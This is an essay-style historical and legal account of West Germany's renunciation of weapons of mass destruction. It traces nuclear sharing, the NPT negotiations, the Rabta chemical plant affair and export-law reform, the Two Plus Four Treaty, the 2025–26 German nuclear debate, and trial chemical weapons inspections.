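At NATO's Paris summit in December 1957, the United States offered its European allies medium-range missiles and other delivery systems, which they could arm with American warheads in a war if the president agreed. On 25 March 1958, after a fierce debate, the Bundestag voted to equip the West German forces with "the most modern weapons" so that they could meet their NATO obligations. This vote was the basis for West Germany's part in nuclear sharing, in which German units operated the delivery systems and the United States kept the warheads.

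The wording of the 1954 pledge would have allowed West Germany to own the warheads outright, but American custody prevented this. According to Schwarz, Bonn did not even have precise information about the American warheads on its soil until 1962.

Using this freedom may have hurt West Germany. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the Western powers leave Berlin. Trachtenberg has suggested that Khrushchev was reacting partly to the prospect of a German nuclear role in NATO. The crisis made Bonn more dependent on its allies just as Adenauer was losing confidence in them.

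Adenauer hoped that a force under NATO's own command would reduce this dependence. In September 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, described to him a plan for medium-range missiles at NATO's disposal, which Adenauer thought excellent. In January 1963 the Kennedy administration offered something weaker, the Multilateral Force (MLF), a nuclear fleet with mixed-nationality crews and an American veto over firing.

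The fleet's purpose was mainly political, since the Americans hoped it would keep West Germany from seeking its own bomb. Military leaders in all the NATO countries considered it militarily useless, according to *Die dritte Atommacht*, Schrafstetter's (1999) study of British non-proliferation policy. Adenauer also had doubts, and later said he had shown interest mainly so that nobody could accuse Bonn of turning down a generous offer.

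The pledge was no obstacle to the Multilateral Force (MLF), but the project collapsed at the end of 1965. Riecke attributes this to French rejection, British indifference and a change in American strategy. The United States now wanted a non-proliferation agreement with the Soviet Union, which would not accept a fleet that gave Germans a share in nuclear weapons. West Germany instead became one of four permanent members of NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, which gave it a voice in strategy but no share in control of the weapons.

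### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT required more of Bonn than the pledge did. States without nuclear weapons had to promise not to make them anywhere, acquire them or accept control over them "directly or indirectly". West Germany would also be making this promise to the Soviet Union, whereas it had made the 1954 pledge only to Western partners. In 1959, during the Berlin crisis, Western officials had considered extending the pledge to Moscow, but Adenauer had angrily refused.

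Bonn first tried to get something in return for signing a nuclear non-proliferation treaty. In July 1965 the foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, said publicly that West Germany could join only after agreement on a joint nuclear force or visible progress towards reunification. Within days the American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, told the German ambassador that Washington would not accept linking the treaty to reunification.

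A coalition of Christian and Social Democrats took office in December 1966 and agreed to sign a treaty that did not discriminate against Germany. Adenauer, then 91, called the NPT a "Morgenthau Plan squared", after the American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

West Germany had no seat at the negotiations in Geneva, so it worked through Italy, which did, and through direct talks with Washington. It had some leverage because Moscow had little interest in the treaty without a German signature. Britain also wanted Germany to renounce nuclear weapons, but Schrafstetter points out that London needed German support for its application to join the European Community. Riecke describes how far Bonn got with its main concerns.

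| Bonn's concern | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Inspection of its civilian nuclear industry | Washington dropped a three-month deadline that could have forced Euratom's members into separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| A future European nuclear force | No change to the text, but Rusk told the US Senate in July 1968 that a federal European state could inherit a member's nuclear status |
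| Disarmament by the nuclear powers | Article VI committed them to pursue it, without a timetable |
| Nuclear sharing | The negotiators took existing arrangements into account and left them in place |
| Soviet claims to a right of intervention under the UN Charter's "enemy state" clauses | The three Western powers declared that the clauses gave no such right |
| Protection if NATO broke up | Washington refused a guarantee |

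Rusk's statement on Europe had less value than it seemed to, because it applied only to a new European state that controlled all its own defence and related foreign policy, and no such state was in prospect. The settlement on inspections mattered more in practice because it let Euratom keep its role in checking German plants.

West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 28 November 1969, shortly after Willy Brandt became chancellor, leading a coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats. European Community members had agreed not to ratify it until Euratom and the IAEA settled how to share inspections. The two agencies reached an agreement in April 1973. West Germany then waited for its partners and deposited its ratification on 2 May 1975.

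The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) barred West Germany from making nuclear weapons abroad or possessing its own, which the 1954 pledge had not done, but it was easier to leave. A member could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, and Bonn had tied its membership to NATO's survival. The pledge had no withdrawal clause. If West Germany had left the NPT, it would again have been free to acquire a bomb, but the pledge would still have barred it from making one at home.

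### Why West Germany did not build a bomb

Riecke considers American pressure the main reason that Bonn signed the NPT. He cites the diplomatic record, in which Washington rejected Bonn's attempts to link the treaty to reunification and made clear that Bonn could not hold out. Gene Gerzhoy goes further in "Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint" (*International Security*, 2015), arguing that American threats to withdraw troops forced West Germany to give up its nuclear ambitions. If that is right, the pledge did little to hold Bonn back. However, pressure over the NPT cannot by itself explain Bonn's restraint before 1963, when Washington was offering German forces delivery systems and a share in a NATO fleet.

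Adenauer's record fits poorly with another explanation, that the American guarantee made a German bomb unnecessary. His confidence in the guarantee fell after the Radford plan and further under Kennedy, and shortly before his death he told Henry Kissinger that no American president would risk nuclear war for Berlin. If trust in the guarantee had restrained him, he should have moved towards a bomb as that trust faded, but he talked about the option more often without acting on it.

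West Germany's dependence on American protection explains this better than trust does. Adenauer doubted the Americans, but he had nobody else to turn to, and trying to build a bomb would have risked their protection before Germany had anything to replace it. Schwarz similarly writes that Bonn could not rebel against powers on which it would depend completely in a crisis.

The Western Allies also kept formal rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole, including reunification. Riecke looked for explicit references to these rights, use of the bodies that administered them, and signs that they shaped the parties' aims. He found that the Allies used the rights only once in the NPT negotiations, to support Bonn in the dispute over the "enemy state" clauses. The rights may still have mattered indirectly, since West Berlin could not survive without Allied protection, but that effect is hard to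 separate from dependence on American troops.

The evidence that domestic opposition restrained the government is stronger for a national bomb than for nuclear sharing. Voters disliked nuclear weapons in 1957 but still re-elected the government that wanted them for the Bundeswehr. Schwarz thinks that trying to become a nuclear power would have been political suicide, because it would have provoked hostile reactions from the Soviet Union and the West as well as opposition at home. No chancellor made the attempt, but the secrecy of the work with France suggests that the government expected trouble both at home and abroad.

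Geppert and Löttel also point to Adenauer's distrust of his own people. He thought the Germans unstable and easily led astray, and wanted to tie them to the West permanently. Kissinger described this "distrust of his own compatriots" in a memorandum for the White House in 1961. Geppert and Löttel acknowledge that they cannot prove it affected his nuclear policy. It also cannot explain what his successors did, and it is hard to reconcile with Adenauer's cabinet statements of 1956. If it did restrain him, it would help explain why he offered the pledge.

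These explanations all hold even if the pledge was a weak barrier. Its influence is clearer in the form that German nuclear policy took. Strauss and Chaban-Delmas planned their joint work on French soil, where the pledge did not apply, and Bonn otherwise sought a share in weapons that its allies had made. Adenauer would hardly have insisted so often that he could revoke the pledge if he had thought it meant nothing. Dependence on the United States probably did more than the pledge to stop a German bomb, but making one in West Germany, the most direct route, would have meant openly breaking one of the agreements that had brought the country sovereignty and NATO membership.

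## How later law closed the gaps, and how the case serves as a precedent

### The licensing gap

West Germany widened its promise on chemical weapons in April 1972, when it signed the convention banning biological weapons. The government declared that it would also not develop chemical weapons, acquire them or keep them under its control, and described this as established policy. Kelle points out in *Preventing Chemical Weapons Proliferation* that no treaty or German statute backed the declaration. The new convention banned the same acts for biological weapons, so only the chemical promise depended on the government's word.

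The declaration did not restrict private citizens. Under the constitution and the War Weapons Control Act of 1961, Germans could not produce chemical weapons in West Germany or use them. For anything else, including work abroad, they needed only a licence. The government could have refused every licence, but the Act covered only finished weapons, not components or know-how, according to *Chemical Weapons Proliferation Mechanisms Behind the Imhausen/Rabta Affair* (Zanders, 1990). A firm that sold a whole chemical plant came under ordinary trade law, which required officials to interfere with business as little as possible.

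### Rabta and the 1990 law

In the 1980s the West German firm Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Some of the trade ran through Belgium. Libya maintained that the plant made medicines.

In November 1984, after indications that German firms were helping to build a chemical weapons plant in Libya, the West German government told the federal export office to send it every application to export chemical plant equipment there. The office had about 80 people to review some 80,000 applications a year, and few of them had the necessary technical knowledge. Officials may also have been cautious because West German intelligence had wrongly believed for more than five years that Libya had a chemical weapons plant at another site, Abu Kammash, an assessment it withdrew in October 1988. Zanders can only speculate about how far this mistake slowed the response to the plant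 at Rabta.

The United States lost patience and made the dispute public just before an international conference on chemical weapons opened in Paris on 7 January 1989. In February Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government published a report on the affair, in which it proposed bringing chemicals and components under the War Weapons Control Act, punishing offences committed abroad, and setting prison terms of two to 15 years. Some smaller measures took effect that April, but the main bill missed the government's deadline of 1 January 1990. Critics accused Kohl's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies, who wanted shorter sentences, of stalling. Meanwhile the plant started up, and in March 1990 American intelligence estimated that it might already have made 30 tons of mustard gas.

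The reform became law later that year. Section 18 of the revised Act prohibits developing, producing, trading in, acquiring, transferring, importing or exporting biological or chemical weapons, or exercising control over them. It also prohibits inducing or encouraging anyone else to do so. Kelle notes that the new penalties covered negligence and applied to offences committed abroad. A German engineer who helped build another plant like the one at Rabta would now be committing a crime under German law.

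The Act still had a weakness because it identified chemical weapons by a list of substances, which would not include a new agent. The 1954 pledge had avoided this problem by defining the weapons partly by their military purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban that opened for signature in 1993, also uses a purpose test. In August 1994, Germany ratified the convention and adopted the test in its implementing law.

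### The Two Plus Four Treaty

The two German states and the four wartime Allies signed the Two Plus Four Treaty in September 1990. In Article 3, the two German governments confirmed that they had renounced the "manufacture and possession of and control over" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and promised that united Germany would do the same.

| | 1954 pledge | Article 3 of the 1990 treaty |
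| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the weapons in Germany | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Making them abroad | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Possessing them | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Controlling them | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Partners | Six West European states | The four wartime Allies |
| Inspection | Agency for the Control of Armaments | None of its own |
| Withdrawal | Under the modified Brussels Treaty, after 50 years and with one year's notice | No clause, but rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) continue |

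In return, the Allies accepted unification and gave up their remaining rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole. Riecke sees a pattern in which the Allies compensated Germany each time it renounced nuclear weapons, first by granting sovereignty, then by allowing integration and finally by agreeing to unification. The nuclear part of the 1990 promise added little to Bonn's obligations, since the NPT already bound it, but the neighbours valued hearing a larger Germany repeat the commitment.

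The chemical part of Article 3 added more, because no existing treaty in 1990 stopped West Germany from possessing chemical weapons made elsewhere. Article 3 made Bonn's declared policy of not possessing them a treaty obligation.

### The end of Protocol III

The members of the Western European Union (WEU) announced in March 2010 that they were ending the modified Brussels Treaty because the European Union's Lisbon Treaty now contained a mutual defence clause. The WEU closed at the end of June 2011. Protocol III was part of the Brussels Treaty and ended with it.

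It is less clear whether Adenauer's declaration still binds Germany as a promise in its own right, but it probably does not. Gabriel Heyl, a researcher on nuclear strategy, mentions the question in Völkerrechtsblog's *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (2026) but leaves it open. States can bind themselves by unilateral declarations, but Adenauer gave this one to treaty partners as part of a bargain, and they recorded it in a treaty that they have since ended.

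This hardly matters for chemical and biological weapons, because the two worldwide conventions and Article 3 forbid them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects German chemical plants. The biological convention has no inspectorate, so nobody checks this part of the old pledge even now. For nuclear weapons, Germany is bound by Article 3 and the NPT. Under the NPT, states without the bomb accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, as the Berlin foreign policy institute SWP (2026) explains.

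The 1954 pledge would matter again if Germany left the NPT. Germany's remaining treaty obligations on nuclear weapons would then depend on how Article 3 of the Two-plus-Four Treaty is read. *Atomare Bewaffnung Deutschlands und Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag*, a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024), calls the article purely declaratory, meaning that it reminded united Germany of duties it already had and created no new ones. If that is right, and the 1954 pledge has lapsed, Germany might be under no treaty ban on nuclear weapons after leaving the NPT.

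That would be a strange result for a treaty meant to settle the matter for good. The declaratory reading fits nuclear weapons, which the NPT already covered, but not the possession of chemical weapons, which no earlier treaty had forbidden to West Germany. If Article 3 created a new duty for chemical weapons, it is hard to see why the same sentence would not create one for nuclear weapons. Article 3 is better read as a commitment of its own, although its reference to continuing NPT "rights" gives the declaratory reading some support.

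In the Völkerrechtsblog article, Heyl also proposes a way out of Article 3 itself, using *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine Adenauer liked to cite. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances if the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Heyl argues that the 1990 settlement assumed a lasting American commitment to Europe. If the United States withdrew, Germany could try to end only Article 3 and keep the rest of the treaty in force.

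The research service had already rejected this argument. It found that no external circumstances had objectively changed, and that changed attitudes and new alliances did not count. It added that the doctrine cannot end a treaty that fixes a border, as this one does. Heyl answers that the border clause can be separated from the weapons clause, and that American conduct since 2024, including an announced withdrawal of 5,000 troops, is more than a change in attitudes. The answer on borders is reasonable, but the case for a fundamental change is weaker, since most American forces and the nuclear guarantee are still in place. Heyl cites two judgments of the International Court of Justice to show that the doctrine binds all states, but the court refused to apply it in both cases.

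### The debate of 2025 and 2026

Geppert and Löttel wrote in 2025 that Europe's long consensus on the German nuclear question had become fragile, as Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons and American protection looked less certain. In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he did not want Germany even to think about having its own nuclear weapons, citing the Two Plus Four Treaty and the NPT, according to MIA's *Merz rules out German nuclear armament* (2026). But he could imagine German aircraft carrying French or British nuclear bombs, as stol.it's *Merz schließt atomare Bewaffnung Deutschlands aus* reported. German jets are already assigned to carry American ones under NATO's nuclear sharing.

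France and Germany began talks on French nuclear protection in 2025 and announced a joint steering group on 2 March 2026. That day, President Emmanuel Macron ruled out sharing the planning of a nuclear strike, its execution or the final decision. France is therefore offering less than the United States does under nuclear sharing. *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* (Höller, 2026) reported that the plan seemed to have tacit American backing.

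In July, France temporarily stationed a nuclear-capable Rafale jet at the Nörvenich air base near Cologne, according to Höller (2026) in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*. Merz announced there that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. Niemann and Ciobanu (2026) reported in *Germany and France initiate nuclear cooperation as Europe seeks greater security independence* that Merz said this complemented NATO's nuclear sharing.

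In August the German government denied a media report that it was considering helping to pay for nuclear weapons sites in France or Britain, and said that deterrence took place within the transatlantic alliance (n-tv, *Bundesregierung lehnt Finanzierung von Atomwaffen ab*, 2026). On 30 November, in answer to a parliamentary question, it stated that Germany and France were fully meeting their NPT obligations (Deutscher Bundestag, *Verpflichtungen nach Nichtverbreitungsvertrag (NVV)*, 2026).

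Others want to go further. Payne's *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?* (2026) lists some members of the far-right Alternative for Germany who have called for German nuclear weapons. Brigadier General Frank Pieper, director of strategy at the armed forces' staff college, said Germany needed its own tactical nuclear weapons. Klaus Naumann, a former head of the armed forces, and his co-authors called for Germany to take part in a European deterrent.

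The cooperation with France also has opponents. A paper before the Bundestag argued that putting French and British weapons to European use would contradict non-proliferation. It added that NATO's sharing arrangements could not justify this, because French weapons are outside NATO. In the foreword to *Die Bombe für Deutschland?*, in which it published a study by Swan, Greenpeace said that a German or European bomb would bring enormous costs and breaches of law without any real strategic gain.

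Germany's parties reject a national bomb, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. OSW reported that public opinion does too, but this overstates the opposition, since one survey Payne cites found people evenly split. In a Forsa poll cited by OSW, 64 per cent of Germans wanted Europe to develop its own nuclear deterrent, which is more support than a national bomb has.

The treaties treat these proposals very differently, mainly according to who would control the weapons.

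| Proposal | Legal position |
| --- | --- |
| French or British protection, with all decisions left to Paris or London | Allowed |
| German conventional forces in French nuclear exercises | Allowed, if they gain no control over the weapons |
| German money for French weapons | Probably allowed; neither the NPT nor Article 3 mentions finance |
| German aircraft for French or British bombs | Disputed, like NATO's nuclear sharing |
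| A European force with German control over weapons | Forbidden by the NPT and Article 3 |
| A German bomb | Forbidden by the NPT and Article 3 |

German funding for French nuclear weapons would be the closest equivalent today to the joint work of 1957 and 1958, and the pledge covers neither. Unlike then, Germany could not now acquire the resulting weapons or share control of them. German criminal law also leaves some room for cooperation, because the War Weapons Control Act exempts nuclear weapons controlled by NATO members from its ban.

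Heyl argues that Germany traded its nuclear option for unification in 1990 and could now trade again, by preparing a legal exit from Article 3 while offering to negotiate better security guarantees. Riecke's finding that Germany gained something from every renunciation partly supports this. But in 1954 and 1990 Germany was offering reassurance, and its partners wanted to give it something in return. Threatening to withdraw that reassurance could alarm the allies whose protection Germany wants, and the threat would be credible only if Berlin could accept the consequences of carrying it out.

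### Trial inspections for the chemical weapons treaty

West Germany used its own record as an argument in the negotiations for a worldwide chemical weapons ban. In December 1978 it invited all members of the United Nations to a workshop on verification. The invitation, *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (Federal Republic of Germany, 1979), cited the country's experience of international controls as evidence that on-site inspections need not harm industry or research. Visitors would see four German plants that made phosphorus compounds, the chemical family that includes nerve agents, and judge whether the equipment could make weapons.

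The WEU inspections did show that industry could live with visits, but not that visits would catch a violation.

The trial inspection of February 1989, held six days before the government published its report on Rabta, was more demanding. The inspectors had to confirm that a plant was making a declared chemical in the declared amounts and no warfare agents. The Conference on Disarmament (1989), the Geneva forum for the treaty talks, published the results.

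The chemical was a common industrial intermediate with uses in medicines and resins. The plant made about 100 tons of it a year, in short runs between some 30 other products, and could have made ten times as much. Five inspectors did the work in one day, after a preparatory visit two weeks earlier:

- They compared the declared quantities with purchase receipts, sales lists, weight cards and the plant's diary. The firm covered the names of suppliers and customers.
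- They took samples from the equipment and tanks and tested whether each contained what the management said it did.
- They mixed the samples and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. The legitimate materials contained none of these, so a positive result would have suggested a warfare agent.

The quantities matched within the margin of error, and the mixture showed no trace of a warfare agent. The inspectors did not see the temperatures, pressures and reaction times, which the firm regarded as trade secrets. The report concluded that routine inspections were generally suitable, but that records would be less reliable at small firms and that a large complex could make a controlled substance in a unit the inspectors were not visiting.

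In August 1989 West Germany tested a challenge inspection, the kind that one state could demand if it suspected another of cheating. The site, an air force ammunition depot of about 150 hectares with some 35 stores, had a few days' notice. West Germany reported that the inspectors learned most from indirect signs, such as protective clothing, the medical station, the treatment of liquid waste and stunted vegetation. They examined only two stores and left sealed containers closed. The report suggested that inspectors could usually tell a liquid chemical filling from explosive with X-rays or a stethoscope, without opening the shell. The team stopped after about six hours and concluded that such an inspection could dispel suspicion "with sufficient certainty".

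That conclusion went further than the test allowed. Both trials showed that inspectors could clear an innocent site without learning its secrets. But neither the depot nor the chemical plant was hiding chemical weapons, so the trials did not measure how often inspectors would miss a violation. France designed a better test in March 1989, in which a plant deliberately diverted a small amount of an intermediate chemical. The inspectors found the discrepancy.

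West Germany held another workshop at Munster in June 1990, recorded in its *CW Verification Workshop, Munster, 14-15 June 1990* (1990). The final convention provides for both routine and challenge inspections. Several countries ran trials, so it is hard to say how much the German trials influenced the text.

Germany remained concerned about equal treatment under the new system. Kelle writes that inspectors began returning to German plants before comparable sites in the United States had been inspected at all. Germany and a few other Western states objected. For 1999, the members agreed to reserve 50 inspections of such plants for states that had been late to declare them, and to carry out no more than 38 in the other states. Germany, which in 1954 had accepted a ban that applied to it alone, could insist in the 1990s that the rules apply equally to everyone, including the United States.

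### Comparisons with other states

Political scientists use West Germany as a case of a state that could have built a bomb but did not. T. V. Paul, in *Power versus Prudence* (2000), pairs it with Japan and argues that both held back because a bomb would have alarmed the neighbours and allies they depended on. Alexander Lanoszka, in *Atomic Assurance* (2018), compares it with Japan and South Korea. He finds that allies can prevent a nuclear programme from starting more easily than they can stop one already under way, and he gives American coercion less weight than Gerzhoy does.

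The main objection to using the case as a model of disarmament is that West Germany had no bomb to surrender. South Africa, which dismantled finished weapons around 1990, had to account for the material in them and for the people who had built them, problems West Germany never faced. West Germany was also under occupation when it made the pledge, so the states asking for it could offer sovereignty in return. Few governments seeking a renunciation today can offer anything comparable. The case is a better model for states like Japan and South Korea, which had the industry to build a bomb but relied on American protection.
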